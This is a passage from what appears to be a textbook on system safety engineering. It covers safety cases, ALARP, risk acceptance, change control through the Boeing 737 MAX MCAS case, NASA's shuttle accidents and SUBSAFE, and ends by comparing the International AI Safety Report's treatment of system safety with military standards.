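Nancy Leveson made a broader criticism in her 2011 paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. Engineers who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and give too little weight to evidence that it isn't. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. Hazard analysts do the opposite, because their job is to find ways the system could hurt someone. The pump's engineers could easily have stopped after 3,000 clean tubes, since that was the result they needed.

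Leveson's remedy is to keep engineers looking for ways the system is unsafe. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", make them shorter and easier to understand, and have people who know the equipment write them. Other researchers, including Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, ask authors to record possible "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false, and to answer each one. The sceptic's column in the pump's table is a simple version of this.

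An independent reviewer can also help, but only with the time and standing to reject the safety case. Nimrod's independent adviser was independent in name only. The pump's manufacturer could pay a second team for each serious flaw it finds, to give the reviewers a reason to keep looking.

Defenders of safety cases can reply that engineers are biased whatever documents they write, and that an explicit argument at least gives critics something to attack. An outsider can see the mistake about the limiter because the claim and the evidence are side by side, but mistakes are harder to see in a case that runs to thousands of pages. Defenders also describe Nimrod as a badly made safety case rather than a fair test of the method. But a method that busy people often carry out badly has a practical weakness, and the problems at the Ministry went beyond one aircraft.

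Evidence that safety cases reduce accidents is weak. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill examined the question for NASA in *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017). They drew on more than 50 sources and interviews with nearly a dozen practitioners, and most of the support they found was experience and expert opinion. McDermid and colleagues say the approach has worked well in aerospace, healthcare and other fields, but they work at a centre that develops such methods and give no accident figures.

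It is hard to tell from before-and-after comparisons whether safety cases improve safety. After the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms, but it also moved offshore safety to a different regulator, and companies changed their equipment. Any of these changes could have caused later improvements. The argument for safety cases therefore rests mainly on what reviewers find when they read a good one, and a manufacturer should not treat a finished safety case as a control in its own right.

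### Acceptance by a named official

No test can determine what "acceptably low" should mean in the pump's main claim. In US defence, officials decide whether to accept a risk, and higher risks require more senior officials. The programme manager normally accepts Low and Medium risks, a more senior programme executive accepts Serious ones, and the head of acquisition for the service accepts High ones. They must decide before anyone is exposed to the hazard, and a trial may need a separate decision.

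At the Air Force test complex, the ranks are lower because the decisions are local. The table uses the Department of Defense's risk levels, which the complex gives different names.

| Risk level | Who accepts it at the complex | How often staff review it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | Commander of the complex | Every year |
| Serious | Group or division commander or director | Every two years |
| Medium or Low | Squadron commander or director | Every three years |

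After the commander accepts a High risk, staff have five working days to notify two higher safety offices. Those offices do not have to agree before the commander accepts the risk.

The crews and technicians who use the equipment bear most of the risk but do not decide whether to accept it. Before an official accepts a High or Serious risk, a user representative of equal rank must formally agree. For a trial, this representative comes from the organisation responsible for the people exposed.

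This system lets investigators find out who accepted a risk and what that person knew. Its weakness is that a programme manager is also responsible for cost and schedule. An engineer who rates a hazard as Medium instead of Serious spares the manager a difficult meeting with a superior and removes the user representative's veto.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British law requires an organisation that creates a risk to reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner killed when part of an underground roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a safety measure only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

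An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject a measure as soon as its cost exceeded its benefit. Under ALARP, the cost has to be much greater:

$$\text{disproportion} = \frac{\text{cost of the measure}}{\text{deaths prevented} \times \text{value of preventing a death}}$$

The courts have not set a number for "gross". Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has pointed to factors ranging from about 2 for low risks to the public to about 10 for high ones, which were discussed at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station.

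Suppose a British hospital group buys 1,000 pumps, and preventing a death is valued at £2 million, a round figure close to the one officials use for road schemes. The other prices are invented, and all the figures cover the pumps' ten-year life.

| Measure | Cost | Deaths prevented | Value | Disproportion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-sealing tube, £1 extra per infusion | £2 million | 4 | £8 million | 0.25 |
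| Battery with a temperature cut-off, £300 per pump | £300,000 | 0.1 | £200,000 | 1.5 |
| Clamp sensor as well as the tube, £200 per pump | £200,000 | 0.0036 | £7,200 | 28 |

The tube is worth buying on any test. The battery costs 1.5 times its estimated benefit, so an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it, but the cost is not grossly disproportionate and the manufacturer should fit it. The sensor would prevent nine-tenths of the 0.004 deaths that remain with the tube, but it costs 28 times the value of that benefit, so the manufacturer could reasonably leave it out.

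That last answer depends on the fault tree. If dried drug disables both the clamp and the seal, as in the earlier example, about 0.2 deaths remain with the tube. The sensor would then prevent about 0.18 deaths, worth £360,000, for the same £200,000. The disproportion falls from 28 to about 0.55, and the sensor, which had looked far too expensive, becomes compulsory. A reviewer should therefore spend less time on the value of a life and more on the estimate of deaths prevented.

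HSE also expects organisations to follow established good practice before they calculate anything, so a manufacturer cannot use a calculation to justify leaving out an alarm that every other pump has.

Under ALARP, workers, patients and neighbours bear the risk, but the company that would pay for a safety measure makes the first decision on whether to adopt it. The company must be able to justify that decision to an inspector or a court, where it has the burden of proof, but a court may not examine the reasoning until after someone has died.

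### Numerical limits

A regulator can instead set a limit in advance. In civil aviation, the limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Dutch planning law requires that, where there are homes, a person who was always at the same spot would have no more than a one in a million chance a year of being killed by an industrial accident.

HSE combines limits with ALARP. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), it suggested that a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, is normally intolerable whatever the benefits, and that a risk below about 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these levels, the organisation must show that the risk is ALARP.

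HSE wrote these figures for workplaces and industrial sites, and patients accept some risks because they need treatment. But the figures show why it matters whose risk an analyst calculates, since an average over all patients would hide the higher risk to those treated often. Without the self-sealing tube, the clamp kills one patient in every 500,000 infusions. Someone who has one infusion a year is well below the public limit, but someone with a long illness who has 100 a year faces a risk of 1 in 5,000 a year, twice the limit.

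With a numerical limit, the regulator decides how much risk passengers, residents or patients may be exposed to. They get the same protection whether or not the company is short of money, and they can object to the limit before anyone is hurt. But the company usually calculates whether it meets the limit, so the regulator needs staff who can check a fault tree in detail and ask why all 3,000 tubes were clean. The limit also gives the company no reason to reduce risk further once it has met it, a problem that HSE's middle band addresses.

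## Managing safety through operation, change and retirement

An official who accepts the pump's remaining risk accepts it for one version of the pump, used in a particular way. Over the next ten years the manufacturer will issue new software, a supplier will change the plastic in the tube, and the hospital will send pumps to wards the engineers never considered. Managers need a way to notice when one of these changes makes the accepted risk figures wrong.

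### Plans and reports

The safety plan now has to cover pumps in use. Managers use it to name the people who keep the hazard log, investigate complaints and approve changes, and to list the events that reopen a log entry. They should also specify whom the safety lead reports to. If that is the manager who has promised new software by June, a safety lead who wants to delay the release needs approval from the person with the most to lose from the delay.

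Near misses are especially useful because they are much more common than accidents. The clamp sticks open 20 times in a million infusions, or about four times a year across the fleet, according to the fault tree. With the self-sealing tube, about one death is expected every 2,500 years, so the hospital group can't check the estimate by waiting for deaths, but it can count stuck clamps. If technicians find 12 in the first year, the estimate is almost certainly too low, because a true average of four would produce 12 or more less than once in 1,000 years. The engineers can then reopen entry H-07 while the seals are still holding.

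Because the new tube hides a stuck clamp from the nurse, technicians should check the clamp at every service.

Staff also have to be willing to report problems. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, NASA told investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of trouble. But according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), staff seldom used the shuttle programme's hazard reports, and engineers worried about a landing with blown tyres ran their simulations "after hours". By contrast, US pilots have been able to report mistakes to NASA in confidence since 1976, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally does not punish an unintentional violation that a pilot reports promptly.

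More reports may only mean that people trust the reporting system more. A manager who sets a target for fewer reports will probably get fewer, whether or not the wards become safer.

### Reviewing every change

Under change control, nobody alters the pump or how the hospital uses it until a reviewer has checked the change against the hazard log. The reviewer finds every entry that depends on the affected part or assumption, rates the risk again and has engineers repeat any test whose results no longer apply. If the risk has risen, someone with the authority to accept it must do so again.

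| Change | Why it looks harmless | What to reopen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new supplier makes the self-sealing tube | The drawing is the same | The 3,000 removals, which tested the old plastic |
| A cancer ward raises the dose limit from 8 to 12 mg/h | It is one number in the drug library | Every entry that relies on the old limit |
| The night shift loses its second nurse | It is a staffing decision | The barcode reader's override, which needs two nurses |

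Small changes can also add up. If three updates each raise the dose limit by 25%, the limit goes from 8 to 15.6 mg an hour, although each reviewer saw only a 25% increase. Reviewers should therefore compare each new version with both the previous version and the one whose risk the official accepted.

### How MCAS grew on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, was a new version of an airliner that regulators first certified in 1967. Its larger engines tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was flying at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail.

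Boeing originally meant MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. In March 2016, a year before certification, it extended MCAS to lower speeds because test pilots had found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at those speeds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the old and new limits. The times in the table assume that the stabiliser moves at 0.27 degrees a second.

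| | First version | After March 2016 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When it acts | High speed, high g-force and high angle of attack | Also at low speed and normal g-force |
| Most it can move the stabiliser at once | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |
| Time needed to move that far | About 2 seconds | About 9 seconds |
| Angle-of-attack sensors used at a time | One | One |
| Hazard rating in normal flight | Major | Major |

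In the first version, a false angle reading alone could not trigger MCAS, because the g-force also had to be high. Boeing had to drop the g-force condition for the low-speed version because an aircraft can stall slowly at normal g-force. One faulty sensor could now trigger a movement more than four times as large. If the pilot used the trim switches and the false reading continued, MCAS would act again five seconds later.

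### What Boeing did not reassess

Boeing reassessed the hazard after the change. Pilots tried the new version in a motion simulator and the rating stayed at "major", according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. But Boeing's simulator tests of the hazard only made the stabiliser move. They did not simulate a faulty sensor, which would also have shaken the control column and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

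The rating determined how much protection the design needed. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out relying on one sensor, since designers must not let a single failure cause a catastrophe. The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. An earlier version of MCAS on a military tanker used at least two sensors, could act only once per activation, and stopped when the pilot pulled back on the stick.

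The FAA also chartered the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans and some safety documents to describe the larger role of MCAS. Boeing told the House committee that it had repeatedly informed the FAA of the wider speed range, and that FAA staff had watched the new version in flight tests. Both accounts could be true, because FAA staff could have known that MCAS worked at lower speeds without knowing how far it could move the stabiliser or how many sensors it used. The panel thought that they would not have learned those details from the documents.

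The FAA had also delegated much of the checking to Boeing. By November 2016, Boeing employees were handling 79 of the 91 certification plans. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 people, 24 of them engineers, while Boeing's certification organisation had about 1,500. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found signs that some of the Boeing employees doing this work for the FAA were under undue pressure.

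Some engineers did ask the right questions. In December 2015, one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS kept working against the pilot, a colleague replied that it was not a safety matter, except that pilots could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". Participants in a review meeting that month considered a false high reading and decided it did not require a redesign.

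Boeing assumed that a pilot would recognise the problem and respond within four seconds, by which time the stabiliser would have moved only about one degree. The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. The panel found no studies to support using that figure for airline pilots. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this internally but did not tell the FAA.

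Airline pilots knew even less. On 30 March 2016, senior managers approved the expansion of MCAS. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the flight crew manual. An FAA official who did not know about the expansion agreed. The House committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot knew about it.

### The two crashes

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left sensor that read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered all but the last few of these pushes, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

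A different crew had survived the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight by switching off the electric trim, a near miss that should have kept the aircraft on the ground. Afterwards the captain reported the airspeed and altitude warnings to an engineer. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, reports that Indonesia's investigators named nine contributing factors. One was that the log did not mention the shaking control column or the emergency procedure the earlier crew had used, so the next crew did not know about them.

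In November the FAA told pilots to use the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, including the cut-off switches. Procedures are the least effective kind of control, and this one required a crew to find the right checklist while several alarms were going off. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 apparently used the switches. But the aircraft was already badly out of trim, and the hand wheel that moves the stabiliser without power is harder to turn in that condition, especially at high speed. The stabiliser's power was apparently back on shortly before the crash, and MCAS activated again. All 157 people on board died, bringing the total to 346.

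Regulators around the world then grounded the MAX. Shepardson (2019) describes Boeing's fix, in which MCAS compares readings from both sensors and cannot act if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. On the two accident flights, the readings differed by about 20 and 59 degrees. MCAS also acts only once unless the problem has completely cleared. The FAA (2021) lists MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its review of the aircraft.

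The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the House report, also blame commercial pressure and an FAA too close to Boeing. Those problems are real, but they don't explain why the hazard became so much worse in 2016. The single sensor and the four-second assumption were older than the redesign. They were less dangerous when the limit was 0.6 degrees, though the 2012 test was already a warning. A good review of the change would have reopened those older decisions. FAA rules did not require such a review, because they focused on the parts of an old design that were changed or directly affected by the change. The panel found that this process worked for separate changes but missed their cumulative effects.

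### Rasmussen and drift

In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), Jens Rasmussen tried to explain how sensible decisions can together lead to an accident. He pictured an organisation moving within three boundaries. It goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, its staff have more work than they can manage if it crosses the second, and it has accidents if it crosses the third. Managers steer away from bankruptcy by cutting costs, and workers avoid overload by finding easier ways to do their jobs. Both tend to move the organisation towards the third boundary, which is hard to see until the organisation crosses it.

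On the pump's ward, for instance, the barcode reader may need three attempts to read a creased label, so the nurses tape a clean label to the side of the pump and scan that instead. The scan no longer checks the bag, but the manager sees an improvement because infusions start sooner and no patient comes to harm.

Rasmussen doubted that campaigns for stricter behaviour would work for long, because the pressures continue after the campaign ends. He preferred to make the boundary visible and give people the skills to work near it. The pump could alert the hospital when a nurse scans the same bag label for the fortieth time, and the manufacturer could fit a reader that can scan creased labels.

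Drift is easier to recognise after an accident than before one, because almost any saving looks reckless after a death. The theory is also little help in locating a particular boundary, so a manager still needs the hazard log to tell a harmless shortcut from one that removes a control.

### Vaughan and the normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how engineers came to accept a warning sign before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing seven astronauts. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets in cold weather. Engineers had seen hot gas damage O-rings on earlier flights, although the design allowed for no damage. After each of these flights, they analysed the damage, concluded that enough margin remained, and recommended flying again.

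In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, which *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) summarises as people gradually redefining an anomaly as normal. Vaughan thought that managers had mostly followed the rules, rather than knowingly breaking them to keep to the schedule. This makes the problem harder to fix, because an auditor looking for violations would have found few.

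The Columbia accident followed a similar pattern. Insulating foam had struck shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to treat the strikes as a maintenance issue. When a large piece hit Columbia's wing in January 2003, engineers estimated the damage with a model designed for objects about 400 times smaller. Managers saw no threat to the flight, and seven more astronauts died during re-entry.

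The Columbia Accident Investigation Board drew heavily on Vaughan's idea, but Vaughan largely wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents, so this is not fully independent support. The foam's history is still strong evidence that people can get used to a warning.

One defence is to decide in advance which results are unacceptable. The pump's engineers recorded no leaks in 3,000 tests. If a seal leaks a few drops in use, they should reopen the entry, and they should have to go back to the official who accepted the risk before they can reclassify such a leak as normal.

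### Authority independent of schedule and budget

NASA had safety staff throughout the shuttle programme, including in the meetings about Columbia's wing, where they were largely silent. The board that investigated the Columbia accident blamed the organisation more than the individuals. The programme controlled cost, schedule, technical requirements and exceptions to those requirements, and it paid for most of its own safety oversight.

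In 1986 the commission that investigated the Challenger accident recommended an independent safety office. NASA created one at its headquarters, but the office lacked direct authority over safety work elsewhere. In 1990 government auditors found that safety staff at NASA's field centres still got most of their funding from the activities they were supposed to oversee. The arrangement had not changed by 2003.

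The board recommended a technical authority funded by headquarters and not responsible for cost or schedule. Only this authority could grant exceptions to technical standards. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly, so the people who wanted to launch could no longer classify a foam strike as routine maintenance. After the MAX crashes, the Joint Authorities Technical Review also wanted manufacturers to have a safety function independent of the design organisation.

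But independence can leave safety staff too far from the work. The Columbia board also found that NASA's system safety engineers were separate from mainstream engineering and had little effect on design. It admired the US Navy's reactor programme, where the engineers responsible for the technical requirements are also responsible for safety. The pump's safety lead could report to the chief executive but still attend every design meeting and have the power to stop a release.

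The board cited the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit organisation that independently checks US Air Force rockets before launch. The failure rate was 2.9% for launches with its involvement and 14.6% for commercial ones. The lower rate is encouraging, but the whole gap can't be attributed to the independent checks because the two groups may have used different rockets and had different budgets.

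### SUBSAFE

On 10 April 1963 the US nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep dive, killing all 129 people on board. Within two months the Navy started SUBSAFE, a programme to keep submarines watertight and able to recover from flooding. The Navy restricted each submarine's depth and manoeuvres until inspectors had recertified it.

SUBSAFE has clear requirements and allows few exceptions. A programme manager can relax a requirement only if both the technical authority and a separate organisation that checks compliance approve. Staff study the loss of Thresher in training. The programme is relatively well protected from budget cuts.

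Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told a House hearing in 2003 that the Navy had lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. Since then it has lost one at sea, Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 people on board. Scorpion did not have SUBSAFE certification, and nobody has established why it sank.

Chance probably doesn't explain such a large drop, but SUBSAFE is not the only possible cause. Many of the early losses involved primitive boats or happened during the world wars. The Navy lost three submarines between the end of the Second World War and the end of 1963, about one every six years, so the rate had already fallen. Even at that lower rate, the Navy would have lost about ten more by now.

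Several earlier submarines were lost to causes that SUBSAFE was not designed to prevent. Collisions with other ships sank S-51 in 1925, S-4 in 1927 and Stickleback in 1958, and a battery explosion and fire sank Cochino in 1949. Losses from these causes stopped too, so better navigation, training and nuclear propulsion probably account for part of the improvement. The record shows that a navy can run dangerous machines for decades with very few losses. It is consistent with SUBSAFE having helped, but it cannot show how much.

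### Do safety management systems reduce accidents?

Many companies now run a formal safety management system, which combines a policy, hazard analysis, reporting, audits and training. *The Effectiveness of Occupational Health and Safety Management System Interventions* (Robson et al., 2007) reviewed the evidence and found 13 studies of adequate quality, only one of which it rated high. The results were generally favourable and none were negative, but the review judged the evidence too weak to recommend for or against such systems.

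Those studies mainly concern workplace injuries, which are common enough to count. A before-and-after comparison is almost useless for disasters that a company might have once in a century. Companies that adopt a system early may also have been more careful already, and better reporting can make the accident record look worse even as safety improves.

The case for managing safety therefore depends more on investigations than on statistics. Before the MAX accidents and both shuttle accidents, people inside the organisation had the warning they needed, but the organisation did not act on it. But investigators choose cases that ended badly, so they see few organisations that had the same faults and no accident.

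### Safety-II and Leveson's reply

Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, thinks the field focuses too much on failure. He calls the traditional approach Safety-I, which aims for as few things as possible to go wrong. Safety-II aims for as many things as possible to go right. Work usually succeeds because people adjust to conditions the designers did not foresee, and the same adjustments occasionally cause accidents. If one infusion in 10,000 has the wrong concentration, a Safety-II researcher would study what nurses do in the other 9,999.

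The answer might be that experienced nurses hang strong bags on a separate hook, although no procedure mentions the habit. A manager who knew this would not remove the hook when tidying the ward.

Nancy Leveson replied in *Safety III* (2020) that Safety-I is a caricature, because system safety engineers have been trying to design out hazards before they cause accidents since the missile programmes. Leveson also objects to relying on operators to adapt, because they may then have to make up for a bad design. An adjustment that has worked many times may cause an accident when conditions change, as the taped label could.

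The MAX gives each side some support. Thousands of normal flights would have revealed little about MCAS, because it was dangerous only when a sensor failed. But the Lion Air aircraft had landed safely despite that failure on the flight before the crash, and asking how the crew managed it might have prevented the crash. Studying successful work is a useful addition to hazard analysis, especially when people have just coped with something unexpected, but it is a poor substitute for designing MCAS to use a second sensor.

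### Retirement

After ten years the hospital group starts to replace its pumps, and for several months both models are in use. If the start button on the new pump is where the old one had "silence alarm", a tired nurse could press the wrong button. The group can avoid this by replacing all the pumps in a ward at once.

The old pumps may still contain opioid, and their batteries can catch fire in a crusher. The pumps may also hold data. In 2023 Deral Heiland, a researcher at the security company Rapid7, examined second-hand infusion pumps and found that many still stored their former hospitals' wireless network credentials. Staff should therefore remove the drug and battery and erase the memory before a pump leaves the building.

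Selling the pumps creates a different hazard. A clinic that buys 50 of them may have no pharmacist to maintain the drug library and no way to receive safety warnings. If the hospital group sells them, it should give the buyer the list of open hazards and tell the manufacturer who the new owner is. The manufacturer should keep the log after the last pump is retired so that engineers can use it when they design the next model.

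## How the International AI Safety Report adapted system safety

The engineers who designed the infusion pump knew what it was for and who would use it. Developers of general-purpose AI know much less about how people will use their models, because users keep finding new tasks for them after release. Over three editions, the International AI Safety Report has considered how much of system safety still applies to these models.

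### Who writes the Report

In November 2023, governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England agreed to support a shared review of the science of AI risks. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. The team published an interim edition in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026.

The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) drew on 96 experts, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. The UK government started the project and helped to run it, but the experts had full discretion over the content. The reviewers included staff at AI companies, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. John McDermid, the York engineer whose work on safety cases was discussed earlier, was one of the senior advisers.

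The International AI Safety Report summarises evidence and does not recommend specific policies. Calling system safety "helpful" is a judgement about the method and does not require any government or company to adopt it. The report also leaves out some things that a military standard has to specify, such as who signs for a risk, because a review of evidence does not need them.

### Three editions

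The interim edition treated system safety engineering as almost the same as risk management, but with more emphasis on how the parts of a larger system interact. It said developers should consider every part of an AI system and the context in which people use it. It reviewed only technical measures, which left out most of the management side of system safety, though it called political, legal and social measures equally important. It also warned that general-purpose AI had no well-established safety engineering practices.

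The January 2025 edition gives system safety its most prominent place, among the key points of the chapter on managing risk. Bengio and colleagues describe an approach that draws on engineering and management "to identify and control hazards" over a system's life cycle. For AI, this includes the interactions between hardware, software, organisations and human factors. They also explain that accidents can have more complex causes than a failed part or a chain of failures. This is Leveson's central argument, and it fits the loss of Mars Polar Lander.

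The same chapter blurs the distinction between safety and reliability. It describes safety engineering as keeping a life-critical system working as intended even when some parts fail, and reliability engineering as "broader in scope" because it also covers less critical failures. This makes safety a branch of reliability. The chapter's entry for "safety analysis" covers only how failed components can lead to hazards, so an analyst who followed it literally could miss faults like the lander's.

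The February 2026 edition no longer lists system safety among its key points on risk management. "System safety analysis" is now one of 14 methods for analysing and evaluating risk, in tables that list 37 practices. The entry is better than the 2025 one. It covers hazards from interactions among subsystems, people and the environment as well as from failures, and it names STPA, a method for finding unsafe control actions.

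The 2026 International AI Safety Report describes the analysis more accurately but presents it as one technique among many. It still covers parts of the broader approach. It reorganises the material into identifying, analysing, mitigating and governing risk, and its tables include monitoring, incident reporting and assigning responsibility, which a system safety manager would recognise. But a reader who knows system safety only from this edition could think an analyst does it once, before release.

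### The definitions compared

The table compares the 2025 edition with MIL-STD-882E, the US military standard. The wording is shortened.

| Term | MIL-STD-882E | 2025 Report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System safety | Using engineering and management principles to achieve acceptable risk, within limits of effectiveness, time and cost | Using engineering and management principles to identify and control hazards |
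| Hazard | A condition that could lead to an accident | An event or activity that could cause harm |
| Risk | Severity and probability of an accident | Probability and severity of a harm from AI |
| System | Hardware, software, facilities, people, data and services | AI models combined with parts such as a user interface or content filter |
| Safety | Freedom from conditions that can cause harm | Avoiding harmful outputs |
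| Life cycle | From design to disposal | From data collection to later changes by other people |
| Who accepts risk | A designated authority, before anyone is exposed | Often the developer or deployer |

The two definitions of risk are nearly identical, but the other differences could affect what an analyst finds or what a manager does about it.

The Report's 2025 definition mentions identifying and controlling hazards but not eliminating them. The military standard's one-sentence definition of system safety doesn't mention elimination either, so this is a smaller departure than it looks. But the standard does include elimination in its opening statement of scope, ahead of reducing risk, and puts it first in its order of preference. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) quotes the Report's definition alongside Leveson's, which lists elimination and control separately.

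The 2025 edition has no equivalent order of preference for the six ways to mitigate risk in its table of practices, so a developer could choose a usage policy without first asking whether the hazard could be removed. One of the experts' own examples, keeping dangerous material out of the training data, comes close to elimination, so the lack of an order doesn't mean they oppose it. Even then, a model might piece the information together from other things it has learned.

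Under the Report's definition, a hazard can be an event, such as someone asking a chatbot how to grow a dangerous virus. The obvious control is then a filter that recognises such requests. Under the military definition, the hazard is the condition that makes the request dangerous, namely that anyone can use a model able to answer it. This definition leads the team to ask whether the model needs that knowledge and whether everyone needs access to the model.

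The Report's wording has the advantage of covering malicious use, which the 2025 edition treats as one of three main groups of risk, along with malfunctions and broader effects on society. The military standard counts only unintentional harm as an accident, which excludes harm that a fraudster or terrorist deliberately causes with a model. The word "activity" in the Report covers such use. The experts could also have covered misuse with a definition based on conditions, as the virus example shows.

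The 2025 glossary defines a system as something users interact with, which leaves the users outside it. This conflicts with the same edition's description of system safety, which includes organisations and human factors. Dobbe objects that so narrow a boundary excludes possible remedies such as training, work protocols or a ban on certain uses. An analyst who applied the same boundary to the pump would include the software and the drug library but not the nurse, and could easily miss the wrong-concentration overdose.

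The term "control" can cause similar confusion. In system safety, a control is any measure that reduces a risk, but the Report's glossary defines control as people's ability to oversee an AI system and adjust or stop it. A team could therefore have many risk-reducing measures in place and still be unable to adjust or stop the system.

**Retirement.** The Report's list of life-cycle stages ends with monitoring and later modification, and does not mention disposal. The pump's manufacturer could at least try to find all 1,000 pumps, but disposal may be impossible for models whose weights (the learned numbers that determine their behaviour) can be downloaded. Bengio and colleagues explain that nobody can recall every copy, and that even a very large model fits on a USB stick.

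### Who accepts the risk

In US defence, accepting a High risk requires a more senior official than accepting a Medium one, and a representative of the people exposed has to agree. The 2025 edition has no equivalent. It notes that developers and deployers often decide for themselves how much risk to tolerate, and that policymakers can give guidance or set restrictions. It also favours having affected communities take part in assessing risks, which gives them less power than a veto would. The 2026 edition adds that there is no established way to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before it releases a model.

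Naming an authority would have been a policy recommendation, so we can infer little about the experts' preferences from the fact that the report doesn't name one. The omission still reflects a gap in AI practice.

The lack of an outside authority matters more when developers measure "marginal risk", the risk a new model adds to what existing technology already poses. Bengio and colleagues think this comparison is important for keeping restrictions proportionate, but warn of a "boiling frog" problem. Suppose each new model raises some risk by 10% over the one before, and each developer calls that acceptable. After ten models the risk is about 2.6 times the original, although nobody approved an increase that large. The experts propose setting a stable limit first. The fixed baseline of "initial risk" in the military standard serves a similar purpose.

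### What the 2025 edition took from other fields

| Practice | Where people use it | Possible use for general-purpose AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety by design | Aviation, energy | Keep dangerous and illegal content out of the training data |
| Safety analysis | Aviation, nuclear power | Work out how the security of the training data affects the whole model |
| SOTIF | Cars | Give evidence that the system is safe when it works as intended |
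| Risk calculations with legal limits | Nuclear power | Have a public body set the highest acceptable risk |
| Safety cases | Defence, aerospace, railways | Argue that the system cannot cause unacceptable harm |
| Defence in depth | Nuclear power, disease control | Control training data and laboratory supplies as well as the model |

The experts also mention audits, safety buffers, standard documentation and ALARP, the British test of whether a risk is as low as reasonably practicable. They give most of these only a phrase. An AI developer would still have to work out what "reasonably practicable" means for a model with hundreds of millions of users, and who should judge it.

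Some of the practices fit AI badly. SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality) suits an emergency braking system because engineers can describe what the system is supposed to do, but a general-purpose model has no comparable description of its intended functions. The experts say that the breadth of uses, many of them unanticipated, makes it harder to show that a model is safe.

The pump's safety case applied only to adult patients on general wards. For AI, Bengio and colleagues suggest a broader case, showing that a system could not cause unacceptable harm in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with a great deal of computing power. Developers then don't have to predict every use, but the case depends on the model being too weak to do serious damage, which will be harder to argue as models improve.

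The experts acknowledge that a safety case may leave out important risks, and that a regulator needs enough expertise to judge it. One remedy they suggest is for outside experts to write a competing "risk case". This would also help with the confirmation bias that worries Leveson, because the outside experts would be trying to show that the system is dangerous.

The most useful idea the report takes from system safety is probably to start analysing risks earlier. According to the 2025 edition, AI risk assessment mostly consists of testing a model after it is built and converting the results into risk estimates, whereas engineers in other industries analyse possible causes and consequences before they finish the design. The experts warn that skipping this step can lead to "major omissions" and wrong estimates of the most important risks. They cite HAZOP, which uses guide words, as an established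 way to find hazards early, though they think adapting such methods to AI needs more research.

Late changes are expensive, which gives developers another reason to start early. The experts cite an estimate that training GPT-4, released in 2023, cost $40 million. A company that discovers a hazard after spending that much would likely rather add a filter than retrain the model, even if retraining would remove more of the risk.

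### The experts' caveats

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that most of the practices they describe are "not yet validated, standardised, or widely used". A method's success in aviation is a reason to try it on AI, but not evidence that it will work there. More than a year later, the 2026 report still found little evidence of how well risk management practices work for AI. It attributed this partly to a lack of incident reporting and monitoring, which also makes it hard to tell whether companies apply the practices consistently.

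The risks are also hard to quantify. The 2025 edition reports that there is no fully validated way to assess the severity and likelihood of harm from general-purpose AI. Small changes to the wording of a question can significantly change a model's test results, and a test may not resemble real use. A developer can still put a hazard in a risk matrix, but the choice of cell may depend mostly on guesswork. The interim team thought uncertain estimates could still be worthwhile, because making them requires analysts to state their assumptions.

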